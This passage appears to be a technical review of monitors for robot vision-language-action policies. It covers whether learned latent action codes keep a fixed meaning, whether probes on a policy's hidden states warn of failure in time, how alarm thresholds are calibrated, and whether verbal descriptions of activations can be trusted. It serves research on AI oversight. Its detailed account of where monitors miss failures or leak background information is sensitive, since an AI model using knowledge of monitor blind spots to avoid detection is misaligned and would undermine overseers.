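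The visual quality of the predictions was a poor indicator of how well an encoder preserved actions. With a larger world model, one pixel-based encoder produced the best images on several measures but preserved actions less well than every semantic encoder.

The two kinds of encoder also failed differently. The pixel-based ones produced coherent scenes with the wrong objects or the wrong outcome. The semantic ones produced predictions that matched the task but were imprecise about geometry and contact, and in one case predicted that a drawer would open less far than it should have. A semantic encoder would probably work better for a monitor that checks whether the soup will end up in the basket, but it might discard the distance needed to apply a rule about how close a knife may come to someone's hand.

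A monitor that predicts effects in a latent space also has a semantic gap, between the world model's latent states and the events they represent. This gap is easier to manage than the one inside a policy because the developer chooses the encoder and can test it on known hazards, and the policy has no control over the encoder.

### Safe movements towards the wrong target

The main objection to judging effects is that a physically safe action can still be the wrong one. When the arm smoothly fetches soup instead of milk, its commands don't reverse, its successive plans agree and nothing spills. The video monitor might detect the mistake, but only because it receives a description of the task as well as the footage.

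Gupta accepts the objection and replies that action checks are the innermost layer of a "defense-in-depth" stack and were never meant to guarantee safety. Other monitors have to check the scene and the task. Litty and colleagues say much the same about Patagonix, and point to separate tools for finding hidden files and network connections. The inner layers are also fast enough to keep even if they catch only some failures, since Gupta's checks take about 13 microseconds per step.

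The chair experiment supports this reply, because STAC and the video monitor each caught the failures the other missed. But extra layers don't help if they all miss the same failures, and further checks on the movement alone would all miss the soup failure.

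## Does a learned action code have a fixed meaning?

A tool for decoding actions is only useful if a code stands for the same movement every time it appears. Binned tokens meet this condition once the monitor has the right range. Latent actions have no fixed scale, because a code represents whatever helped the model predict the next video frame. If that meaning shifts with the background, the camera or the robot, a better decoder can't close this part of the gap, and a monitor would do better to examine the commands or their effects.

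### What the training objective rewards

In symbols, *o* and *o*′ are two consecutive observations, *z* is the latent action and *ô*′ is the model's prediction of *o*′. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to minimize the average squared error:

*z* = encoder(*o*, *o*′)

*ô*′ = decoder(*o*, *z*)

minimize the average of ‖*o*′ − *ô*′‖²

No action appears in these formulas. Zhang and colleagues define the code developers want as one that contains as much information as possible about the action and as little as possible about exogenous change or *o* itself. They then work out how close the training objective comes to this goal.

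To get an exact answer, they replaced both networks with linear maps and assumed that changes add up, so that *o*′ = *o* + *q* + *ε*, where *q* is the effect of the action and *ε* is the exogenous change. If neither *q* nor *ε* is correlated with *o*, the objective becomes principal component analysis of *q* + *ε*, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A code with eight numbers therefore records change along the eight directions in which the frames change most, regardless of what caused the change.

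Suppose a robot's actions change the image along one axis with a variance of 1, people in the background change it along a separate axis with a variance of 4, and the code is a single number. If the code records the action, the background's variance of 4 remains as prediction error. If it records the background, only the action's variance of 1 remains. Training minimizes this error, so it produces a code that records only the background, and a monitor could learn nothing about the action from it. If the background's variance is 0.25 instead and the robot moves exactly as before, recording the action leaves the smaller error, so the code records the action.

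Zhang and colleagues found the same switch in simulations with eight-dimensional actions. The code first captured whichever was stronger, the action's effect or the exogenous change. When the exogenous change was stronger, the code captured it at every length they tried. A longer code can hold both, but a monitor then needs labelled examples to separate them. Random sensor noise did much less harm because it spreads evenly over all directions and so doesn't change which ones vary most.

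They also found that a code's meaning can drift without any exogenous change. The code can contain part of *o*, because the decoder also has *o* and can subtract the excess. "No movement" might then have different codes in different kitchens. Developers can discourage this by cropping the frames differently for the encoder and the decoder, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a simplified version of this works in the linear case.

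The other problem comes from expert demonstrations. If an expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the decoder can predict the action's effect from *o* alone, and the code only has to record departures from the usual action. A code of zero could then mean "reach forward" at the table and "let go" over the basket. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend more varied data, but many robot datasets are recordings of people skilfully steering a robot through a task.

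### The next frame leaks into the code

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends the linear analysis by modelling the background as a separate state that changes independently of the robot. It proves that if the background's changes vary in every direction, the best code always depends on the background of the next frame.

The best code must contain some information about the next background. The decoder receives only the current frame and the code, and it can't infer the next background from the current frame or the action, so any information about that background has to come through the code. If the code contained none, the decoder would make errors in the directions that it uses the code to predict. A different encoder could remove those errors by putting the missing information into the code, so the original code wouldn't be the best.

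This is consistent with the example in which the code recorded only the action. The background there never changed the image along the action's axis, so exogenous change didn't vary in every direction. If the background also varied by 0.25 along that axis, the code would record the sum of the two, and a fifth of its variance would come from the background. Complete separation seems unlikely in real video, where shadows and passers-by alter many of the same pixels as the arm.

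Lee and colleagues tested for this leak in LAPA. They used a dataset that contains each recorded movement twice, once with the original robot and once with a simulated robot of another type in its place. They gave the encoder the original current frame and the altered next frame, then gave the decoder the resulting code and the original current frame. The predicted frame looked like the altered frame, but it would have shown the original robot if the code recorded only the movement.

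Prediction quality was measured in decibels, where a drop of 10 means ten times the squared error. Compared with the true next frame, the predictions were 7.3 decibels worse than the model's normal reconstruction, or roughly five times the squared error. Compared with the altered frame, they were only 1.9 decibels worse than the model's normal reconstruction of altered video, or about one and a half times the squared error, so the decoder was largely copying the future frame out of the code.

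The swap is a harsh test, because a robot in real video doesn't change into a different robot between two frames. It shows that the code can carry the appearance of the next frame, but not how much of the code appearance takes up in ordinary video. The linear simulations are more informative about that. The more often Lee and colleagues made the background change, the more the codes varied with the next background, and the larger a linear probe's error in predicting the action.

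### Why the remedies work

In this analysis, the amount of exogenous change in the observations depends on how often the background changes and how much each change affects the observation. Developers can't stop people from walking past the camera, but they can use an encoder whose output changes less when people do. Lee and colleagues tried replacing raw pixels with DINOv2, a vision network whose features often focus on objects.

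A second remedy needs recordings of the same movement against two backgrounds. The encoder infers the code from one recording, and the decoder uses it to predict the next frame of the other. Information about the first background doesn't help this prediction, so training favours codes that capture what the two recordings have in common. In the linear case, with suitably scaled data, this amounts to canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in which two sets of measurements vary together. The recordings can also come from two cameras filming the same robot, in which case the viewpoint differs instead of the background.

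The third remedy is to train the code to predict something that hardly depends on the background, such as the motor command. Lee and colleagues prove that

average of ‖*W*(*z* − *z̃*)‖² ≤ 6*L* + 3*η*

Here *z* and *z̃* are the codes for the same movement against two backgrounds, and *W* is the linear map from the code to the target. *L* is the average squared error in predicting the target, and *η* is the most that the target can change with the background. If *L* and *η* are both small, the two codes must be nearly the same in every respect that affects the predicted target. To constrain the whole code, the target needs at least as many numbers as the code. A seven-number command can't constrain all of a 32-number code, so the parts that don't affect the prediction may still vary with the background.

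A few labels may be enough to make the code capture the action. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, labelling 1% of the data was enough even when the exogenous change was stronger. Optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves, can help without labels, but it also captures unrelated motion, such as a passer-by's. CARE's tracked points probably help in a similar way.

Lee and colleagues then trained LAPA's model from scratch on BridgeData V2 with each remedy. The reading error in the table is the error of a linear map that predicts the hand's change of position from the code, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. The last column repeats the swap test. A positive number means the prediction was closer to the altered frame than to the true one.

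| Training | Reading error | Leak in the swap test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard objective | 0.42 | +0.7 dB |
| Prediction across backgrounds | 0.36 | −3.2 dB |
| DINOv2 features | 0.32 | −3.4 dB |
| Action labels | 0.12 | −4.0 dB |

All three remedies reversed the leak, but only action labels made the movement easy to read, and that version had an advantage because it was trained on the quantity the test measures. Lee and colleagues left rotation and the gripper out of the test because no version predicted them better than guessing the average, which they attributed to the small training dataset. A monitor using these codes could partly infer where the hand was going, but not whether it was about to let go.

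In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) remove the background from the objective. A segmentation model finds the robot's pixels, starting from a box drawn around the robot in the first frame, and only errors on those pixels count, so recording the background does not reduce the error. They tested this on two sets of simulated tasks, with and without moving video backgrounds. In the first set, the versions with moving backgrounds also had a shifting camera and changing colours. For a standard model, these changes raised a linear probe's error from 0.30 to 0.51 in the first set and from 0.07 to 0.31 in the second. With the robot-only objective, the probe's error rose only from 0.21 to 0.23 and from 0.08 to 0.09.

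These distractions were synthetic, and real scenes may be harder to divide into robot and background. The method may also have a drawback for monitoring, because the resulting code may record the arm's movement more reliably but capture less of what the movement did. The encoder still receives the whole image, but training doesn't reward it for recording that a cup fell over unless this also changed the robot's own pixels.

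### When actions can be recovered in principle

If a video is compatible with several explanations, even a perfect training method can't recover the actions from it. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a television that keeps changing channels. Someone may be using a remote control, or the television may be broken, and the video could look the same either way.

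Suppose a television's next channel is 1 or 2, each half the time. The viewer may be pressing two buttons equally often, with each button always selecting its own channel. Or, with the same presses, each button may select its own channel three times out of four and the other channel otherwise. Both explanations predict an even split, so no amount of video of this viewer's screen could show which is correct.

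Videos of several people can decide it, if the television responds to a button in the same way whoever presses it. For demonstrator *e*, the probability of the next observation is

*p*(*o*′ | *o*, *e*) = Σₐ *p*(*o*′ | *o*, *a*) π*ₑ*(*a* | *o*)

The first factor in the sum is what action *a* does, which is the same for everyone. The second is how often demonstrator *e* chooses it, so any difference between demonstrators must come from their choices. Many combinations of effects and choices may still fit the data, and Schur's method picks the one in which the actions' effects differ as little as possible while still fitting. He proves that this recovers the true actions, apart from their names, if each action has a distinguishable effect and the demonstrators are diverse enough. The number of actions must also be known, and there must be at least as many demonstrators as actions.

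The diversity condition is demanding. With two possible actions, it requires one demonstrator who always takes the first action in a given situation and another who always takes the second. Suppose instead that the buttons never fail, and one viewer presses the first button 90% of the time while another presses it 10% of the time. The method would produce a wrong model, in which each viewer always presses their preferred button and the buttons work 90% of the time. With more actions, the demonstrators can be somewhat less consistent, but they still have to differ widely in every situation.

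The names of the actions are a separate problem, because the method could assign the same action the number 1 in one scene and 2 in another. Schur proves that each action keeps the same name across scenes if the possible observations form one connected whole and the actions' effects change smoothly across it. A few labelled examples then fix the names everywhere. If the observations fall into separate groups, each group needs its own labelled examples.

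The theorem is hard to apply directly to robots. It covers a fixed list of actions, but a robot arm moves continuously. It also assumes exact knowledge of the probabilities, which a finite dataset can't provide. Different robots can't serve as the diverse demonstrators either, because a robot's body affects the next image directly, not only through the action the robot chooses.

### From one camera to another

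A code could be free of exogenous change and still mean different things in different places. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Olaf-World* that the standard objective does nothing to prevent this. For example, +1 could mean "left" in a kitchen and "right" in a workshop. The decoder sees the current frame, so it can recognize the room and apply the correct rule. Its predictions, and therefore its error, are the same as with a consistent code. But a monitor that learned the code in the kitchen would read every sideways movement in the workshop backwards.

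The proof covers any reversible recoding that depends on the setting. Many models add a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard distribution, but the numbers in a code can still swap places or change sign from one setting to another. This only shows that the objective permits inconsistent codes. Networks often process similar scenes in similar ways, so training could produce consistent codes anyway.

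Jiang and colleagues tested this with game-engine video of a character that can move in four directions and look in four directions, filmed in first person in some scenes and third person in others. They trained a linear probe to classify the action from codes in one view, then tested it on codes from the other. They compared their own model with AdaWorld, an earlier model that uses the standard kind of objective. Their model adds a shared reference to the objective. A separate video network measures how the scene changes over a short clip, and training aligns the clip's average code with the direction of that change. The scores are macro-F1, which gives each of the eight actions equal weight and is 1 for a perfect probe.

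| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AdaWorld | Olaf-World |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-person | First-person | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| First-person | Third-person | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Third-person | Third-person | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Third-person | First-person | 0.50 | 0.59 |

AdaWorld's codes were hard to read in both views, but a probe trained on first-person video did as well on third-person video as a probe trained on third-person video. Much of the codes' weakness was therefore poor readability rather than a change of meaning between views. The shared reference made the codes much easier to read and improved transfer in both directions, but a probe trained on the other view still scored about 0.2 lower than one trained on the view being tested.

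Some of the gap may be unavoidable. Looking left and looking right matched least well between views, and Jiang and colleagues point out that these actions produce different visible motion when the camera is behind the character. A code that describes visible change can't be the same for both views.

Testing in only one view can also lead a developer to choose a reference network whose codes transfer worse to other views. In a shorter training run, they compared two video networks as the reference. Within first-person video, the codes scored 0.70 with the first network and 0.66 with the second. When they moved the probes to third-person video, the scores fell to 0.30 with the first and 0.47 with the second.

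### From one robot to another

The strongest evidence for stable codes comes from two papers on transfer between robots. In *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision*, Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues (2026) used two simulated two-armed robots, each of which demonstrated three tasks that the other did not. One policy learned from all the demonstrations to output latent action codes, which each robot's own decoder turned into joint commands. They then tested each robot on the other's tasks. Its decoder had not been trained on codes from those tasks, so the robot could succeed only if the codes still decoded to suitable movements.

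| What the policy learned to output | Success on the other robot's tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Joint commands | 24.0% |
| Codes trained without action labels | 36.0% |
| Codes trained to predict joint commands | 34.0% |
| Codes trained to match similarities in joint movement, within each robot | 46.0% |
| Codes trained to match similarities in hand movement, within each robot | 53.0% |
| Codes trained to match similarities in hand movement, within and between robots | 61.3% |

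In the bottom three rows, training makes two codes as similar as the movements they stand for, but doesn't require them to predict commands. Training codes to predict joint commands didn't help with transfer, perhaps because the robots need different joint commands to make the same hand movement. The best version's success rate was 69.3% on each robot's own tasks and only eight percentage points lower when the robots exchanged tasks. This is good evidence that a code can keep its meaning across tasks and, to some extent, across robots.

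Transfer between robots depended on the right inputs and enough action labels. Adding the wrist cameras slightly raised success on a robot's own tasks but cut success on the other robot's tasks from 61.3% to 46.0%. In a version with action labels for only 15 episodes per robot, transfer success was 31.0%. Training the decoders on all 150 episodes raised this to 65.7% with the same codes. A monitor's decoder would probably need a similar amount of labelled data.

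Alvarez and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the robot from a code, and it was right every time for every kind of code they tested. The codes may differ between robots even for the same movement, or the classifier may have recognized the task, since the robots had demonstrated different tasks. A classifier could identify the robot 77.9% of the time even from the true hand movements, which contain no joint commands.

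Alvarez and colleagues tested a third robot that had not been used to train either the codes or the policy. A new decoder could turn its codes into commands, with about twice the error of the decoders for the original robots. When they encoded recordings of two tasks, decoded them and replayed the commands, the new robot succeeded in three of six attempts, compared with five of six for the original robots. When the existing policy chose the codes, the new robot failed in all 300 episodes. They suspect that the policy couldn't handle images of an unfamiliar robot, in which case the codes may not have caused the failures.

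In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions*, Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues (2026) trained one set of codes on three large datasets: people handling objects, a two-armed humanoid, and the single arms in DROID. They trained the codes to predict the recorded motion of the hand and the camera as well as the next frame. When they plotted 7,000 of the codes in two dimensions, those from all three datasets overlapped. Codes from a human video also made the model generate video of a robot making a similar movement, and codes from a robot video did the same for a human.

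When Huang and colleagues trained without the motion labels, the human and humanoid codes still overlapped, but DROID's codes formed a separate group. They suggest that this is due to the camera angle, since the human and humanoid datasets show the view from the head and DROID shows the view from the side. This fits the other evidence that codes learned from video alone depend partly on how the scene looks.

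Overlap on a map is weaker evidence than a working decoder, because codes can occupy the same region even when the same movement has different codes. Huang and colleagues also gave the current image to the network that turned these codes back into motion, so that its output could depend on the viewpoint. Even in this favourable case, they didn't rely on the code alone to determine the movement.

### Evidence that would settle the question

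A monitor needs a decoder that can be fitted in one setting and still work, unchanged, in others. Only Jiang and colleagues tested this directly, on game footage with eight actions. Alvarez and colleagues kept their decoders fixed across tasks but trained a separate one for each robot. Lee and colleagues and Fechner and colleagues each tested their probe on the same kind of video they had trained it on. For now, it seems safest to trust a decoder only for the cameras and robots on which it has been checked against real commands.

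A more decisive experiment would use recordings of the same movements with different backgrounds, cameras and robots, together with logs of how the hand moved. Researchers would train a decoder to predict the hand's movement from the code in some settings, then measure its error in the rest, scoring position, rotation and the gripper separately. They could compare it with a decoder that also receives the current image. If both worked equally well, the code would have a fixed meaning, and the engineering view would be right about latent actions. If only the decoder with the image worked, a monitor could still decode the actions, but it would have to interpret the scene as well. If both failed in new settings while the model still predicted frames accurately, better decoders wouldn't help.

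Such a test would still only show what an outside reader can extract from a code. To find out what the code does, researchers could replace the code a policy has just produced with one recorded for the same movement in another room or on another robot, and measure where the hand goes.

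## Do a policy's hidden states give reliable warning of failure?

A monitor can be useful without decoding any movements if it can detect from the policy's hidden states that a run is heading for failure. Several groups have built such monitors since 2025, on the theory that hidden states give more warning than commands do.

A policy computes its hidden states from its inputs, so they contain no facts about the world that an outside monitor couldn't get from the same inputs. They could still help a monitor, because the network has already interpreted the scene, and because they may reflect what the policy is going to do before its commands show it.

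### Training a failure probe

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, set out a recipe that later monitors build on or compete with:

1. Run the policy many times and save the hidden states of its last layer at each step, just before the network turns them into tokens or movements.
2. Label each run a success or a failure. Nobody has to mark the moment when a run went wrong.
3. Train a small network of one or two layers to give high scores to the steps of failed runs and low scores to the steps of successful ones.
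4. Choose a threshold, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds it.

They tested this on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST in simulation, and on π0-FAST with a real Franka arm. The real arm performed 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, with 30 successes and 30 failures of each. They always kept some tasks out of training (three of the 13 on the real arm), because a general-purpose robot will meet tasks for which nobody has collected failures.

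The LIBERO simulation ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted steps would perfectly separate successes from failures. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues scored all runs of a task only up to the length of the shortest one.

Labelling whole runs causes another problem. If a robot grasps a carrot properly and then misses the bowl, training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train a probe so that its highest failure score in a failed run exceeds its highest in a successful one. Training also finds the point in each failed run where the score rises most sharply, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. In LIBERO, this training raised balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points over a version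 that gave every step the label of its run.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid the need for failures altogether. They train a linear probe on successful runs to predict how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The monitor then compares the probe's reading with the clock:

lag = predicted share remaining − (1 − time elapsed / average length of a successful run)

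If a task usually takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10. A reading of 0.8 remaining at that point gives a lag of 0.3, and a large enough lag raises the alarm. The lag also grows with time if the reading stays the same, so any run that goes on too long will eventually set off the alarm. That is sensible for a stalled robot, but it means a clock alone might achieve part of the monitor's accuracy. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't compare the monitor with a clock.

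Probes trained for other purposes can also predict failure. Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained probes on the action expert of π0.5 to read the direction of the action and the state of the gripper, again in LIBERO. The direction probe's confidence was the strongest predictor of failure. Measures of which image regions the policy attended to also predicted failure, and the gripper probes did so less well. A comparison with probes trained on random labels indicated that the signal depended on real directions. Since the direction is part of the command, an outside monitor might get a similar signal by sampling several commands and measuring how much they differ.

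### Setting the alarm threshold

SAFE and Hide-and-Seek turn scores into alarms using conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from successful runs kept out of training. In its simplest form, a developer takes 19 such runs, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the highest of the 19. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm. Both monitors use a version in which the threshold changes during the run, to allow for scores that normally drift upwards. At each moment, the threshold equals the average score of successful runs plus a margin.

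As with STAC's threshold, this limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch failures. The limit holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, and a new task breaks that condition. Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level on two of the five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three.

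*VLAConf* (2026) separates scoring from calibration and uses recorded outcomes to turn the score into a probability of success, which is easier for an operator to act on.

### Hidden states compared with commands and images

Bhardwaj and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using π0.5 on six simulated manipulation tasks from VLABench. They tested each monitor on 600 runs, half of them failures. For the last column of the table, they trained the monitors on three tasks, tested them on the other three, and averaged the results over all 20 ways of dividing the tasks. ACE is the part of FIPER that measures uncertainty about actions. FAIL-Detect learns what successful runs look like and treats anything unusual as a sign of failure.

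| Monitor | What it reads | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | Hidden states | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Progress Probe | Hidden states | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| FAIL-Detect | Hidden states | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| FAIL-Detect | Images | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| ACE | Commands | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| STAC | Commands | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The best monitors read hidden states, but reading them wasn't enough to make a monitor reliable. On new tasks, FAIL-Detect did much worse with hidden states than ACE did with commands, probably because a new task looks unusual even when the robot is doing it well.

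Gu and colleagues' simulations gave a more mixed result. On new tasks, SAFE was clearly ahead for OpenVLA in LIBERO and for π0 in SimplerEnv, a simulator that copies two real robot set-ups. For π0-FAST and π0 in LIBERO, monitors that sampled ten sets of commands at each step scored slightly higher (0.85 against 0.84, and 0.75 against 0.73), but those gaps are much smaller than the variation between choices of tasks. The methods differed more in computing time. With ten samples, π0 took about one and a half times as long and π0-FAST more than twice as long, while SAFE added less than a millisecond.

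On real robots, the command monitors did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. A faster, single-sample version of STAC had an AUROC of 0.45 on Gu and colleagues' familiar tasks and 0.38 on the new ones. SAFE scored 0.87 and 0.64, so it lost most of its advantage over guessing on the new tasks.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran six tasks on a Franka arm and scored each moment of a run instead of the whole run. ACE and STAC averaged below 0.6. Progress Probe ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. The paper reports an average of 0.78 for the probe, but the six scores it lists average 0.72. Strangely, the probe scored higher on pouring, at 0.84, when that task was left out of its training. With only 20 runs per task, the individual scores are too noisy to support strong conclusions.

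Park and colleagues report the best results for new tasks on a real robot. On an xArm 6 controlled by π0.5, Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 in one set of tasks and 0.97 in another, compared with 0.80 and 0.88 for SAFE. Monitors that sample the policy repeatedly were too slow for the robot, so Park and colleagues tested them only in simulation. On new LIBERO tasks, the best of these monitors scored 0.67 for OpenVLA and 0.73 for π0, compared with 0.83 and 0.89 for Hide-and-Seek. On new VLABench tasks with π0.5, Hide-and-Seek scored only 0.71. All these figures are averages over thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs, which is a lot for a robot in regular use.

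None of these studies tried the simplest command monitor, Gupta's count of direction reversals, which predicted failure well in simulation. The evidence against command monitors is therefore weaker than it appears from the table.

It is harder to show that hidden states beat images. π0.5 grew out of PaliGemma, a vision-language model that learned from images and text, not robot actions. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same progress probe on PaliGemma's hidden states and got an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.93 for π0.5 in the same comparison. Learning to act improved the signal, but most of it was already available from PaliGemma. Robometer, a separate video model with 4 billion parameters, reached 0.92 on familiar tasks after further training on successes and failures. It took 550 milliseconds for each reading, compared with 0.026 milliseconds for the progress probe. On this evidence, the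 policy's hidden states give a modest gain in accuracy over images and a very large gain in speed.

### Unfamiliar disturbances

A probe can score very well in testing because it has learned to recognise the test conditions. Mahato and Ren (2026) examined this in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, using five LIBERO tasks. They covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced its success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear probe on hidden states from one layer to identify the steps just before a failure. Within failed runs, the probe ranked the last 15 steps before the failure above earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A monitor that slightly altered the image and measured how much the commands changed scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

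When Mahato and Ren shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the same probe scored 0.689. That is better than chance, so the probe had learned to detect more than black rectangles. It might have learned to detect poor images in general, or to track how far the task had progressed. Even the score of 0.972 is generous, because the training and test runs began with the objects in the same positions and used the same random seed.

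The probe also raised too many alarms. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 95% of the steps in undisturbed runs stayed below it. Warnings were active for only 2.63% of steps, but each run has so many steps that this came to an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed runs. Still, an operator who got three warnings in a typical run would soon ignore them. Conformal calibration avoids this problem by limiting false alarms per run instead of per step.

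### Averaging across tokens

A network has a separate hidden state for each token or position, but a simple probe takes a single vector, so many developers average the states. Grant and colleagues found that averaging can destroy information the policy needs.

Researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features and then reconstruct it. They put the reconstructed states back into the running policy to test whether it still worked. For π0.5, they averaged the states over the 50 positions of an action chunk before reconstructing them. The reconstructions explained more than 95% of the variance, yet the policy's success rate in LIBERO fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. When they reconstructed each position separately, the success rate was 81.3%.

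The high reconstruction score probably measures how closely the rebuilt states match the averaged ones. If so, it can't reflect what the averaging removed. Grant and colleagues found that averaging erased the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

The effect depends on the model and on how the states are put back. OpenVLA-OFT also collapsed, from 95.4% to 7.3%, but SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 did about as well with averaged states as with separate ones, and X-VLA did better. OpenVLA-OFT no longer collapsed when Grant and colleagues added the change to the original state instead of replacing that state, which preserved whatever the autoencoder had missed.

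A failure probe doesn't have to control the arm, so averaged states may be good enough for it. Bhardwaj and colleagues' probe averages over positions and still works. It reads the vision-language part of π0.5, and in one LIBERO suite the policy had success rates of 60% to 85% when states in the last four layers of that part were averaged. But a monitor that averages over π0.5's action positions may lose information about when in the chunk the gripper will open, and a good reconstruction score won't reveal the loss.

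### How many alarms are real

Suppose a robot runs 1,000 episodes and fails in 100. A monitor catches 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of the successes. It gives 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 80 of its 170 alarms are real. The same monitor looks very different when failures are more or less common:

| Failures in 1,000 episodes | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
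| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Researchers usually test in conditions close to the top row. Half of Bhardwaj and colleagues' test runs failed, as did half of Gu and colleagues' runs on the real arm. A robot good enough for regular use would be nearer the bottom row. AUROC is the same in all three rows because it doesn't depend on how common failures are.

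A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. When Bhardwaj and colleagues allowed false alarms in 5% of successful runs, Progress Probe caught 64% of failures. At those rates, 1,000 episodes would produce 64 correct alarms and 45 false ones if 100 episodes failed, but about 6 correct alarms and 50 false ones if only 10 failed.

Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If every alarm stops the robot and calls a person over, most of those visits will be wasted when failures are rare. If an alarm only starts a more careful automatic check, a false one uses a little computing time. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* takes this approach. A small probe, trained on successful runs, predicts where the robot intends to grasp. Defences that need more computation run only when the intended target looks wrong,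 the execution looks uncertain or the policy appears to be breaking a rule. In simulation, this improved running time by up to 40% compared with a system that didn't adapt its checks. The saving depends on a sensitive probe, because the heavier checks don't run on failures the probe misses.

### Whether the warning comes in time

With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, Progress Probe had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the run and 19% by halfway. A version of SAFE that takes earlier steps into account had caught 11% and 37% at the same points. An alarm in the second half of a run may be early enough for a stuck robot, but probably not for one pouring coffee beans, because the warning has to come before the beans miss the bowl. The time between the alarm and the harm is therefore more informative than an average alarm time.

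For π0-FAST in LIBERO, SAFE predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the probe was presumably detecting a difficult task or starting position rather than a mistake in progress. Such a warning would still be useful, but an outside monitor might be able to give it from the first camera image.

Action chunks limit how quickly a monitor can react. A monitor that reads the policy's hidden states gets a new reading only when the policy plans again. π0.5 plans 50 commands at a time. If the robot carries out 50 commands a second and plans again after 25, the readings are half a second apart. A can that slips from the gripper just after a reading won't affect the hidden states until the next one. OpenVLA produces one command at a time, so its monitor gets a reading for every command.

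A probe can still block a chunk before it starts, but to react to events during a chunk, the robot also needs a monitor that watches the joint sensors or the camera continuously.

### A comparison that would settle the question

A fair test of whether access to hidden states helps would train several monitors on the same runs, with the same labels and similar networks. A command monitor would get repeated command samples and simple measures like direction reversals. An image monitor would get the camera images, the instruction and the proposed commands, interpreted by an ordinary vision-language model. ReAP is fairly close to this, since it predicts risk from images and a proposed action chunk. A third monitor would get all of these inputs plus the policy's hidden states. The test should also include a monitor that uses only elapsed time, to show how much of the accuracy comes from run length.

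The test runs should use new tasks, starting positions and disturbances, with failures about as common as in real use. Researchers would set each monitor's alarm threshold to give the same number of false alarms per run, then count the failures each monitor caught early enough to prevent harm. If adding hidden states raised that number, the policy's internals would contain a usable warning that the images and commands don't provide in practice. Otherwise, the remaining reason to use hidden states would be speed, which could still be enough for a robot that has a tenth of a second to choose its next movement.

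## Can descriptions of internal states in words be trusted?

Translating hidden states into sentences is the most direct attempt to close the semantic gap. A monitor's rules are already in words, and a translation could mention anything in the hidden state, while a probe can only read the property its developer chose in advance. The main evidence on whether such translations are true comes from language models. For robots, researchers have tested the related question of whether a VLA's written reasoning matches its movement.

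### Describing a state and rebuilding it

In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that trains two copies of the language model being studied (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short snippets about it. The other copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the hidden state from this text alone. Training reduces the reconstructor's error and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that keep that error small.

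Nobody has to know what a hidden state contains, which avoids the shortage of labels that limits a reporter trained on people's answers. But the verbalizer has never received a hidden state as input, so at first it writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads hundreds of thousands of text snippets and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Both copies learn from these guesses, and a penalty then keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the guesses.

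The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h* is the hidden state, *ĥ* is the rebuilt version and *h̄* is the average hidden state. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the rebuilt states have an error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

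### Evidence that the descriptions are useful

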